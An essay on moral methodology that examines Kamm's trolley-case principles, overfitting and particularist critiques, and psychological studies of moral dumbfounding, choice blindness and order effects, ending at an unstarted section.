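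Kamm argues that in Bystander, the trolley's moving away is the five's becoming safe, not a cause of it, because nothing else threatens them. The harm the trolley does on the side track therefore also counts as coming from the good. In Footbridge, the trolley's hitting the man causes the rescue, so the principle forbids pushing him. It also forbids using Foot's gas, which causes the patients' recovery and directly kills the bystander.

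Kamm deals with Loop by distinguishing two dangers to the five. The trolley threatens them from the front, and turning it creates a new danger from behind. Apart from that new danger, turning the trolley frees the five from everything that threatened them. Hitting the person on the loop therefore protects a rescue that turning has already achieved rather than producing one, so the principle permits turning. It does not permit giving the trolley an extra push just to make sure it hits him.

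Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect distinguishes acting *because* a harm will occur from acting *in order to* cause it. Kamm thinks we can do the first without intending the harm, and that it can be permissible where the second would not be. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao 2008) explains the distinction with Kamm's example of a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they would not hold the party if they had to clean up alone. They hold it because they expect the guests to feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted. In Bystander, the harm is a foreseen side effect. In Footbridge, the agent acts in order to have the trolley hit the man. In Loop, on Kamm's account, the agent turns the trolley in order to remove the danger from the front, and does so because the person's body will deal with the danger from behind.

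Two further cases add a deadly tractor also heading for the five. In the first Tractor Case, the turned trolley hits a person whose body stops the tractor. In Tractor Case II, the trolley also kills a person, but he plays no part in the rescue because the trolley presses a switch that stops the tractor.

| Case | Kamm's verdict | Principle of Permissible Harm | Doctrine of Triple Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
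| Bystander | Permissible | Permits | Permits |
| Footbridge | Wrong | Forbids | Forbids |
| Foot's gas | Wrong | Forbids | Permits |
| Loop | Permissible | Permits | Permits |
| Tractor Case | Wrong | Forbids | Unclear |
| Tractor Case II | Permissible | Forbids | Permits |

Neither principle matches all six verdicts. The Doctrine of Triple Effect still permits merely foreseen harms, so Foot's gas case counts against it as much as against double effect. Triple effect also gives no clear answer in the first Tractor Case, because its verdict depends on how we describe the agent's aim. If the aim is only to get rid of the trolley, the case resembles Loop. But that alone would save nobody, because the tractor would still be coming, so it is more natural to say the agent also aims to stop the tractor with the person's body.

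Tractor Case II is a problem for the Principle of Permissible Harm because turning the trolley does not amount to the five becoming safe. The tractor still threatens them until the switch stops it. Kamm accepts that her principle gives the wrong result here and blames "generalizing from too narrow a set of cases". She suggests that the good must come first only when the harm helps to produce it. When the harm is a side effect, it is enough that the harm comes from removing one of the threats to the five. This revised principle matches all six verdicts.

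Kamm's principle needs another condition to handle a different case. A bystander is voluntarily keeping five people alive with his own life-support machine. To save eight other people from a trolley, he can turn the trolley either towards one person or towards the machine's connection. Kamm thinks he should cut off the machine, although five people will then die instead of one. She therefore requires that the people we save would have had a complaint if we had not saved them.

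### Substitution and subordination

Kamm answers the charge that the principle is ad hoc by arguing that it may express an idea about persons. She suggests that we *substitute* people for others who were in danger when we harm them permissibly, and *subordinate* them to others when we harm them impermissibly. She offers this as a hypothesis and does not work it out in the lectures.

Someone who started with this idea and had no verdicts about tractors could reach Kamm's verdict in both cases, including the one her original principle got wrong. In the first Tractor Case, the victim serves as a barrier for the benefit of the five, which looks like subordination. In Tractor Case II, he only takes their place in front of the trolley, which looks like substitution.

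Loop is a more awkward case. The five survive only because the trolley hits the person on the side track, and that looks like subordination. Norcross reports that Henry Richardson, another critic of Kamm, concludes that turning the trolley there is wrong, which would allow a much simpler account of what we owe to persons. Kamm still holds that turning it is permissible, and says that people are subordinated only when they are used "in certain ways". We can find out which ways only by going back to the principle that the idea of subordination was supposed to justify.

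The idea of subordination is also too loose to distinguish the gas case from Bystander. The doctors don't use their victim, but Kamm says they subordinate him by treating harm to him as less important than using the gas. We could equally say that the bystander treats harm to his victim as less important than turning the trolley. Norcross makes the related point that we can justify the death in Bystander only by referring to the good of the five, so being useful to others can't be what distinguishes subordination. The idea would constrain the principle more if Kamm had ever given up a confident verdict because of it, and Loop was the obvious case in which to do so.

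### Unrealistic cases

Trolley cases tend to be strange in the same ways. Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, complains that in these cases we know exactly what each choice will cause, the agents are individuals rather than institutions, the victims are identifiable people close by, and nobody has to make the same choice twice. An engineer who sets a speed limit faces none of these conditions. She knows roughly how many people will die but not who they are, and her decision will apply to millions of journeys.

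Kamm answers that artificial cases work like scientific experiments, in which we hold most things fixed so that two theories give different results. She adds that the same question arises if we can divert a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city to a small town. The philosophers Stoner and Swartwood point out that the surgeon case tests a very general belief, that we may kill one person to save five. If the verdict is right, this one case refutes the belief, even if a surgeon is unlikely ever to face that choice.

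This is a good defence of using artificial cases to refute a principle, but it doesn't justify building a principle from such cases alone. A chemist who runs every experiment at the same temperature learns little about what happens at others. Similarly, we can't learn from trolley cases how much risk of killing an unidentified person is acceptable, because the outcomes in those cases are certain.

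### Unreliable verdicts

Norcross tested his students with a case by Peter Unger in which a trolley is heading for six people. We can do nothing, turn it towards three others, stop it with a second trolley carrying two people who will die, or stop it by sending a large man on motorised roller skates into its path. Between 75% and 85% of the students who saw all four options said that it was at least permissible to use the man. Other students saw only the first and last options, and in all but one class, 65% to 75% of them said that doing nothing was the only permissible choice. Yet all the students agreed that the two middle options made no moral difference.

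Kamm points out that an extra option can properly change what is permissible. If we can stop a murderer by shooting him in the leg, we are not allowed to kill him, though we might be if there were no other way to stop him. But this doesn't help Norcross's students, because they regarded the extra options as irrelevant. Norcross also found that fewer of them would turn the trolley if they considered the surgeon case first.

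He also reports that nobody he asked shared some of the judgments Kamm's argument depends on. In one case, we have already turned a trolley away from five people and towards three, and we can now turn it again so that it kills only one. Everyone he asked said we may turn it again, but Kamm thinks we may not. She may see something other people miss, but Rawls excluded judgments that come from applying a principle, and someone who has worked on these principles for decades may find it hard to tell which of her judgments are still independent of them.

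Thomson changed her mind about Bystander. In 2008 she considered a bystander who could turn the trolley onto either himself or the other person. She argued that he may not sacrifice someone else when he could sacrifice himself, and that he is not obliged to sacrifice himself, so he should let the five die. Even when he cannot turn the trolley onto himself, she said, he cannot decently impose on someone else a sacrifice that he would refuse to make. She concluded that Foot had been right and that there was no trolley problem left to solve.

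The evidence that we may turn the trolley was weaker than it looked. In 1985 Thomson wrote that everybody she asked agreed about the driver, the surgeon and the footbridge, but she reported her verdict on Bystander only as her "own feeling". She then judged Loop largely by its resemblance to Bystander, so the two verdicts were not independent. If we may not turn the trolley in Bystander, and the extra bit of track in Loop makes no difference, as she claimed, then we may not turn it in Loop either. Much of the theory that Thomson and Kamm developed to explain why we may turn the trolley would then have nothing to explain.

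Thomson gave an argument for her change of view, though, and revising a judgment in response to an argument is part of reflective equilibrium. Kamm thinks the argument fails because we may sometimes impose losses on others that we would not accept ourselves. For example, someone with a spare life preserver may throw it to five drowning people instead of to one, although he would not have to give up his own life for the five. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also argues that Thomson's later view is mistaken. So it remains unclear whether her change of view in 2008 was correct.

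### Overfitted principles

Even if our verdicts about realistic cases were reliable, many different principles could still fit them. Norcross calls Kamm's use of her method "Ptolemaic", and Williamson makes much the same charge against definitions of knowledge. Norcross's best example concerns the two dangers in Loop. Suppose a heavy pedestrian is about to cross the track and the trolley will just miss him. If we speed up the trolley, it will hit him and stop before it reaches the five. Speeding it up removes the danger that the five will be hit at the old speed and creates a danger that they will be hit at a new one. If we count dangers by speed, Kamm's reasoning about Loop seems to permit speeding up the trolley, and Norcross suspects that most people who share her general outlook would object.

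Liao has the same worry about the Doctrine of Triple Effect. He finds it implausible that the agent in Loop aims only to protect the five from the front, since a collision from behind would kill them just as surely. Kamm answers with another case, in which the turned trolley stops but starts a wagon rolling towards the five. The wagon is clearly a new danger, and she thinks Loop is morally no different. This gives her some reason to treat the danger from behind as new. She would still need to explain why a different direction makes a danger new but a different speed does not. Until she does, she can choose whichever way of counting dangers gives the verdict she wants.

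Powers uses both Tractor Cases to illustrate the proposal to rely less on cases that no simple rule generates. If a model of when we may harm one person to save many gives a bad result in the Tractor Cases, perhaps we should not have applied it to those cases. Powers allows that some strange cases may matter a great deal, so the objection is not that the Tractor Cases are unrealistic. Powers also grants that anyone looking for an exceptionless moral law has to account for them, as Kamm does.

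Powers's advice suits the first Tractor Case better than the second. People often face more than one danger, as they do in Tractor Case II, even if that case looks bizarre. If the five on the track were also bleeding and needed a doctor, turning the trolley would not by itself make them safe, and Kamm's original principle would forbid us to turn it. Kamm would have left a serious fault in her principle if she had set the case aside.

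Her approach has also succeeded with a case it was not built to fit. Suppose the driver can save the five only by pressing a button that drops a large man in front of the trolley. Foot's principle seems to permit this, because the driver will otherwise kill five people himself. Kamm's principle forbids it, because hitting the man would cause the five to be saved. She published the principle several years before she first discussed this case, and its verdict seems right. The success is modest, since the case differs from Footbridge mainly in who does the killing, but someone who had patched Foot's principle to fit the bystander case could easily have got this one wrong.

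### Moral grammar and legal distinctions

Kamm allows that people may rely on principles they cannot state. The legal scholar John Mikhail develops a similar idea into a psychological theory. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he takes up Rawls's comparison of morality with grammar and proposes that people unconsciously analyse an act into ends, means and side effects. On his account, they then apply rules that resemble the law's prohibitions on battery and homicide, together with a version of double effect.

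A web survey of several thousand people, published in 2007 by Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. In a version of Loop, 56% thought it permissible to turn the trolley. When a heavy object behind the person would stop the trolley instead of his body, 72% thought so. The two tracks look almost the same, so many people seem to notice whether the victim is a means or a side effect. Many people in the survey also rejected the Loop verdict that Kamm worked hard to accommodate.

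Intricate rules are not a problem if we are describing psychology. We can test a proposed rule, as in syntax, by checking whether it predicts what other people will say. But everyone could accept a moral rule that was wrong, whereas a construction is grammatical if competent speakers all accept it. So even a perfect description of our moral grammar would not by itself justify the rules it describes, and Kamm needs the idea about persons to justify them.

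Lawyers accept distinctions as fine as Kamm's. Judges routinely reason from case to case by comparing details, a method called casuistry. In 1884 English judges rejected a necessity defence from two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. But in 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker one. Judge Alan Ward confined the ruling to cases in which nobody can save one person without causing a second person's death, the second person's continued life will soon kill the first, and only the first can live independently.

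The judges had practical reasons for drawing a narrow distinction, even though it looks like a gerrymandered principle out of context. The twins were real, and the judges had to decide quickly. They also could not dismiss the 1884 ruling as a mistaken intuition, because courts are expected to follow earlier decisions and people rely on them. The distinction let them decide the new case without disturbing the old one. Moral philosophers have no such reason to protect an earlier verdict. Thomson could withdraw hers about the bystander without changing anyone's legal position.

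## The particularist charge that fitted principles are false or empty

Anyone who fits a principle to verdicts assumes that there is one to find, which moral particularists doubt. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes as perhaps the strongest defensible version of their view, some moral principles may be true, but moral judgment can be rational without them. On this view, a morally sensitive person does not need principles, and relying on them may even lead her into error.

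Particularists argue that fitted principles are either false or empty. A principle short enough to use is false because it has counterexamples. If it is amended to escape every counterexample, it becomes empty because it only lists the cases. It then gives no new verdicts and doesn't explain the ones we had already reached.

One argument that short principles are false, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout the history of the subject without any of their proposals winning wide agreement. This is weak evidence, since philosophers don't widely agree about particularism either.

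A better argument starts from how easily new facts reverse a verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, who oppose particularism, give an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our first verdict. Particularists think that however we amend a principle, some further fact could show it to be false. Richard Holton calls this the supersession argument in his part of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002).

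### Pleasure and sadistic pleasure

The particularists' leading example is enjoyment. If I would enjoy doing something, that is normally a reason for me to do it. But a torturer's enjoyment doesn't seem to be a reason to torture, and may even count against it. We could amend the principle so that only non-sadistic enjoyment counts. Garrett Cullity, in his half of the exchange, doubts that this is enough, because people can be malicious without being sadists. They can also enjoy watching others come to harm without malice, or enjoy destroying things when nobody gets hurt.

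It seems to Cullity that the only succinct way to cover all these exceptions is with an evaluative word, by saying that *innocuous* or *morally permissible* enjoyment is a reason. That principle may well be true, but it is empty in a different way from a list, because we can't apply it until we know which enjoyments are morally permissible.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, explains such cases by holism about reasons, which he defends in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). According to holism, a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against an act in another, or not count at all. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, recounts two of Dancy's earlier examples. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the lender stole it. And when Dancy had to hurt his daughter to remove a pin from her heel, he thought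 the pain did not count against doing so. The second example is less convincing, because Dancy grants that a painless method would have been preferable, which suggests that the pain did count against the act but was outweighed by the need to remove the pin. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act.

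Even if holism is true, it does not rule out principles. Suppose that enjoyment always counts in favour of an act, unless the agent enjoys someone else's suffering, in which case it always counts against the act. Enjoyment then counts for some acts and against others, as holism allows, yet the rule has no exceptions. More generally, Schroeder (2007) points out in *A Matter of Principle* that an exceptionless rule can divide all possible cases into those where a feature counts for an act, those where it counts against the act and those where it does neither. Dancy admits that he was sometimes "rash enough" to claim that holism makes principles impossible.

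Holton illustrates this with a compost heap. Alkaline scraps are good for a heap that is too acidic and bad for one that is already alkaline, so whether a scrap's alkalinity is a reason to add it depends on the heap. But a few principles about acidity, volume and worms cover the whole subject. A particularist therefore also has to claim that morally relevant considerations never run out, or at least that there are too many to survey.

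Dancy falls back on the claim that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures are never good. Schroeder suspects that Dancy's real target is only the assumption that every reason derives from some feature that is a reason in all circumstances. Someone could reject that assumption and still hold a completely general theory, for example that acts are wrong only because God forbids them.

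### A true principle that nobody can use

Most particularists accept supervenience, the claim that cases alike in every descriptive respect are also alike morally. If two acts of torture match in every detail, one cannot be wrong and the other permissible.

Supervenience guarantees that a true principle exists. Holton pairs a complete description of a possible case, including the statement that the description is complete, with the correct verdict. Every case that fits the description must have the same verdict. Joining these pairs for every possible case gives a principle that is never wrong, but it is infinitely long because there are infinitely many possible cases.

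The existence of this principle is no evidence that anyone's verdicts are correct. In the earlier example with 32 kinds of case, the principle would be a table with 32 rows. A table can be written to fit any set of verdicts, so a reasoner whose verdicts are all wrong can be as confident as anyone else that one fits theirs.

The full version doesn't help with new cases either. A complete description includes details such as the date and the agent's shoe size, so no two real cases fit the same description, and we can never use the verdict on one to work out the verdict on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers on both sides generally agree that such constructions should not count as moral principles, because they contain irrelevant information and explain nothing.

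### The argument from competence

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be something better than an infinite table. Tsu (2012) sets out and criticises their reasoning in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. We learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. They argue that finite creatures could not do this unless wrong acts had some descriptive pattern in common that we can pick up. The pattern may be enormously complicated, and it may only require that every wrong act has at least one of several features. They add that we apply words because of how things are, so if wrong acts had nothing in common, it would be incredible that people use the word so consistently.

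Tsu collects several replies. Jay Garfield argues that a pattern would have to be short and clear for us to learn it, and nobody has managed to state one. Another reply draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify robins as birds faster than they do penguins. This suggests that we learn a concept from its typical members and not from a feature that all its members share. Tsu also points out that we consistently use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry.

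Garfield's reply doesn't support any particular fitted principle. If Rawls's comparison with grammar is right, we may well have learned a moral pattern that we can't state. But to show that a principle matches that pattern, its author can only compare it with people's verdicts, the same verdicts the author fitted it to. A pattern in how people use the word "wrong" may also include their shared mistakes, as it would have among Kant's neighbours.

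### Principles that allow for exceptions

Other replies try to make room for exceptions inside a short principle. Holton adds a clause he calls "that's it". For example, if an act is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it. The clause means that no other true principle, combined with the facts, supersedes this one. Killing in self-defence isn't a counterexample, because a more specific principle about self-defence applies.

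Holton still counts as a particularist because he thinks no finite set of principles yields every correct verdict. But he also thinks each correct verdict follows from some true principle. He compares this to Gödel's proof that no finite set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic, which nobody takes to show that arithmetic is arbitrary. His principles serve to justify verdicts, and he concedes that they are of little use for discovering what is right, because we never know which set to start from.

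Williamson, the critic of overfitting, raised a problem with the "that's it" clause. Take the absurd principle that if an act is a killing, and that's it, you *should* do it. Only a killing to which no superseding principle applies could refute it. But we can always construct a superseding principle by adding an irrelevant condition, such as that if an act is a killing and grass is green, you shouldn't do it. This principle is more specific than the absurd one and contradicts it, and because grass is green, it supersedes the absurd one for every killing. No case can then refute the absurd principle, so it comes out true.

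Holton answers that such "gerrymandered constructions" are not moral principles, because a moral principle contains no unnecessary clauses, though he admits that the details are not obvious. So his proposal relies on the distinction that was in doubt, between an exception with a rationale and one without. The clause does hide the exceptions, but it is still useful, because anyone who calls a case an exception is committed to a further true principle that covers it, and we can ask what that principle is.

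In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend default principles, which hold other things being equal. We use defaults in everyday reasoning too. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we withdraw that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. McKeever and Ridge also argue that complete, exceptionless principles underlie the defaults. A practically wise person who has all the facts can judge correctly even in entirely new circumstances. They argue that she could not do this unless the possible reasons, and the conditions that can defeat them, were few enough for her to check.

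If McKeever and Ridge are right, the dilemma fails, because a principle that stated every exception would be finite and perhaps usable. Schroeder objects that we can believe in moral knowledge without believing that anyone could judge every new case correctly. McKeever and Ridge also accept that almost anything can be evidence for or against a factual belief, yet people gain factual knowledge without a short checklist. Even if their argument succeeded, it would show only that a list of exceptions exists. Until someone writes that list down, people can use "other things being equal" to explain away any verdict that conflicts with the principle.

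Pekka Väyrynen requires the exceptions to a moral principle to have a common source. In his *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009), the principle about lying is that an act's being a lie is always a reason against it, provided that the act has whatever property makes lying a reason against an act. He calls this property the normative basis. Väyrynen acknowledges that the principle is close to empty on its own. To use it to identify which lies are exceptions, we need a theory of what the normative basis is.

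He offers two toy theories of why lying is bad. One is that it undermines useful practices such as trusting people's word, and the other is that we owe the other person the truth. Lying can be excusable under both theories in Diplomacy, a board game that is no fun unless the players lie. Under the first, the lies are harmless if they don't reduce trust outside the game, and under the second, the players have agreed to be deceived. But the theories differ when someone tells a dying friend a lie that nobody will ever discover, because the lie undermines no practice but we may still owe the friend the truth.

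This is the best of the replies, because a theorist who has named a basis can no longer add exceptions one at a time. The same property has to explain why each lie is or isn't wrong. The reply still has two gaps. Väyrynen allows that a basis may have its own exceptions, for instance when someone deserves to be deceived, so a theorist could go back to adding exceptions, this time to the basis. The obvious basis is also sometimes evaluative itself. Enjoyment may be a reason only when its object is worth enjoying, but "worth enjoying" helps no more than "innocuous" did.

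Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, treat many moral principles as generics. A generic is a general statement without a word like "all" or "most", and it can be true despite many exceptions. For example, "lions have manes" is true although lionesses have none. If "lying is wrong" is a generic, it can be true even if some lies are permissible.

Lerner and Leslie also explain why stronger principles are tempting. In experiments by Leslie and colleagues, adults often accepted false universal statements when the corresponding generic was true. They accepted statements like "all tigers have stripes" 78% of the time and statements like "all lions have manes" 51% of the time. Ignorance does not explain this, because on 40% of trials in a later experiment, people accepted a universal statement like the one about lions and then correctly said that only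 one sex has the feature. Lerner and Leslie infer that people make the same mistake about morality. "Lying is always wrong" may seem self-evident only because "lying is wrong" is true, in which case seeming self-evident is not evidence that the universal principle is true.

The inference is plausible, though these experiments did not test moral statements. But generics can be true despite counterexamples because they commit us to very little. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true even though very few mosquitoes do. If "lying is wrong" allowed as many exceptions, it could fit almost any set of verdicts about particular lies, and we could not use it to decide whether to tell the next one.

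### Giving up the verdict or the principle

Particularists and critics of overfitting both distrust a principle patched to fit every verdict. Critics of overfitting prefer a simpler principle and reject the verdicts that don't fit it, while particularists keep the verdicts and give up the principle. Kamm instead keeps her verdicts and continues to look for a principle that fits them.

Lerner and Leslie disagree with Hanson and Huemer mostly about how often verdicts about cases are wrong. Lerner and Leslie hold that we should always favour the principle that fits more of our judgments about cases, unless we have some independent reason to doubt those judgments. Hanson and Huemer think we have such reasons. So did Peter Singer, who suggested in 1974 that all our intuitive judgments about cases may come from discarded religions, "warped views of sex and bodily functions" or customs that groups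 once needed to survive. He proposed starting again from principles as close to self-evident as possible. Lerner and Leslie's argument threatens that plan too, because a sweeping principle may seem self-evident because we confuse it with a generic.

Particularists avoid gerrymandered principles by not fitting principles at all, but they also lose the warning that comes when a verdict conflicts with a strict principle. They can still compare cases directly and notice, for example, that a husband's authority over his wife resembles other kinds of domination they condemn. But they must judge which resemblances matter, and a bias that distorts the original verdict may distort that judgment too.

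Suppose two torturers cause the same pain, and one enjoys the work while the other is bored. If enjoyment always counts in favour of an act, the first torturer's act is slightly less bad. A critic of overfitting might accept this and argue that our contrary reaction may be a fear we mistake for a judgment about the act, since people who enjoy cruelty are more likely to repeat it and we have good reason to fear them. A particularist would trust the reaction and conclude that enjoyment sometimes counts for nothing or makes an act worse. Both agree that the torture is wrong in each case, because the victim's pain far outweighs any enjoyment, so more verdicts about which acts are wrong would probably not settle their disagreement.

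## How people justify moral verdicts after reaching them

One psychological explanation of our reaction to the cheerful torturer is that fear produces the verdict, and we then rationalize it with claims about the value of enjoyment. Over the past 25 years or so, psychologists have tried to find out how often people justify moral verdicts this way.

### Verdict first, reasons second

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) proposed that moral verdicts usually come from intuition. When someone hears about an act, she suddenly senses that it is good or bad, without being aware of weighing any evidence, and this intuition produces her verdict. She reasons only afterwards, typically because somebody has asked her to explain herself, and she looks for arguments that support her verdict. Haidt compares her to a lawyer building a case, whereas earlier psychologists had pictured her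 as a judge who considers harm, rights and fairness before ruling.

In Haidt's model, reasoning can sometimes change a moral verdict. One person's arguments can change another's verdict, mostly by triggering a new intuition. People can also change their own minds by imagining themselves in someone else's position, or occasionally by logic alone. He thinks this is rare, though less so among philosophers. He offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

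If Haidt is right, some of the coherence in people's moral beliefs comes from fitting beliefs to verdicts they have already reached. In 1991 Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who believed life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and they inferred that the belief explained the opposition. Haidt replies that people who already oppose abortion may adopt the belief because it supports them. In wide reflective equilibrium, a belief about when life begins would be part of a background theory. If people adopt it because of their verdict, it gives that verdict no independent support.

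### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) gave the story to about 30 students at the University of Virginia. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* reports that they also used a story about cannibalism and one about a man who can save his wife only by stealing a drug, and asked students to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach and to sign away their souls.

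An interviewer argued against whatever reasons the students gave. The share of students who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20% to 32% during the interview, so about two-thirds still disapproved at the end. Many said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which means holding on to a moral judgment without being able to support it. Their report became famous, although it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

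Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the students had reasons and that the interviewer had refused to count them. They first asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the relationship would not suffer, and the average answer was 25. They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved, and none changed their minds. At some point 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. Yet all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer asked about this inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would occur.

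In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues used a stricter definition. Students counted as dumbfounded only if they accepted that the act was harmless, believed that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone, and still disapproved. Four students met this definition. When an interviewer went over their answers with them, one stopped disapproving, another gave up the principle about harm, a third explained that he had only been reporting what most people think, and the fourth did not change any answers.

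These studies show that most people who condemn Julie and Mark have a reason available, but not that the reason produced the verdict. Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues make this point with the example of a man who turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and he replies, "Yeah exactly!" He agrees that the crowd is a reason to stay away, but it isn't why he declined.

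McHugh and colleagues excluded people only if they both agreed with a reason they were offered, based on harm or a moral norm, and gave that reason in their own words to explain their verdict. For reasons based on harm, people also had to apply the same principle elsewhere, for example by saying that boxing is wrong because it can hurt someone. In the largest study, 345 of 502 people remained, and 69 of them (20%) were dumbfounded, meaning they said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. The boxing test is too demanding, since someone can consistently object to damaging a family and accept the risk of a broken nose. But even when McHugh and colleagues excluded everyone who agreed with either kind of reason, as Royzman and colleagues had done, 9 of the remaining 84 people were dumbfounded.

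Other studies have found similar rates. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) repeated the original interviews, and people admitted to having no reasons 17% of the time. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave four stories each to 42 Chinese students and 181 Indian participants, and about half of each group was dumbfounded at least once. The effect extended beyond taboos, as more of the Indian participants were dumbfounded about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley (26%) than about incest (18%).

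Dumbfounding is therefore probably real but much less common than Haidt's account suggested. Most people who condemn an act can say why, and for anyone worried about spurious coherence that is the harder case. A dumbfounded person can at least see that she has nothing to support her verdict. Someone who easily thinks of a good reason can't tell from the reason itself whether it had any influence on her. (The same is true of language models, whose stated reasons may have had no part in producing their answers.)

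### Defending the opposite answer

People sometimes give reasons for choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness". Some people justified their choice by pointing to features that only the face they had not chosen had.

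Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate how far they agreed with 12 statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. About half the participants rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden patch of glue had pulled off a slip of paper, reversing two of the statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that email monitoring should be forbidden now saw the same rating next to a statement that it should be permitted.

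Participants corrected only 47% of the reversed answers, even counting those they claimed to have noticed only after the researchers explained the trick. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Indifference explains only part of why people miss these reversals. People noticed more often when their answers were extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had chosen the very end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing than anyone else. When the statements were about current issues, politically active people noticed more often than others.

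These people may still have had real opinions. Most of the statements concern questions with serious considerations on both sides, so an honest person could argue for either. Participants also had good evidence of what they thought, since they could see their own handwriting next to the statement. It was reasonable for them to trust that evidence and try to recall their reasons. But the reasons they gave cannot have led them to the answer on the page, because they never gave that answer.

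The result also raises a difficulty for Haidt. Hall and colleagues think it supports his claim that people construct reasons after reaching a verdict, but they point out that if strong gut feelings had produced the original verdicts, the reversed ones should have felt wrong.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have since found choice blindness in many other areas. An Argentine team found in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* that people were less confident about altered answers even when they did not notice the change, so something of the original opinion seems to have survived. But Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found in 2018 that false feedback about people's political opinions shifted those opinions, and that the shift was still present a week later.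 The shift was considerably larger among people who had also argued for the altered answer, so inventing reasons for a position can make people hold it more firmly.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested Haidt's expectation that philosophers would do better. Professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judged pairs of cases, and the study varied which case came first. The pairs concerned double effect, the difference between acting and failing to act, or moral luck (whether people deserve more blame when their actions happen to turn out badly). The order changed the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. Participants then answered questions about the general principles behind the cases, and the principles that philosophers endorsed also depended substantially on the order in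 which they had read the cases.

Suppose one philosopher reads the footbridge case first and condemns pushing the man. That verdict makes her more inclined to condemn turning the trolley too, and she does. Having treated the cases alike, she doesn't need the doctrine of double effect, which would distinguish them. A colleague reads about turning the trolley first and allows it, then condemns pushing the man, and finds that double effect explains the difference. Each has a principle that fits her verdicts, but they disagree only because the experimenters gave them the cases in different orders.

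This is the closest evidence we have of people fitting moral principles to accidental verdicts. It isn't conclusive, because the order of the cases might have influenced the principles directly rather than through the verdicts. The experiment also measured what philosophers endorsed in one sitting, whereas someone like Kamm returns to the same cases for decades. But such philosophers also started with some case, and we don't know whether starting with another would have led them to a different principle.

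Knight's example of order effects on philosophers comes from a later study by the same researchers, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015). They also varied the wording of a choice between two public health programmes, describing the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as other academics. Making some participants wait and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case didn't reduce these effects. Philosophers who described themselves as experts on these issues were no less susceptible.

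These results count against what philosophers call the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that defenders of traditional methods had objected that most experiments on intuitions tested only people without philosophical training. In 2021, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases but had a slight advantage in some cases. Training may therefore help a little, but not enough for philosophers to assume their verdicts are free of these biases.

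### Evidence that shifts to fit the verdict

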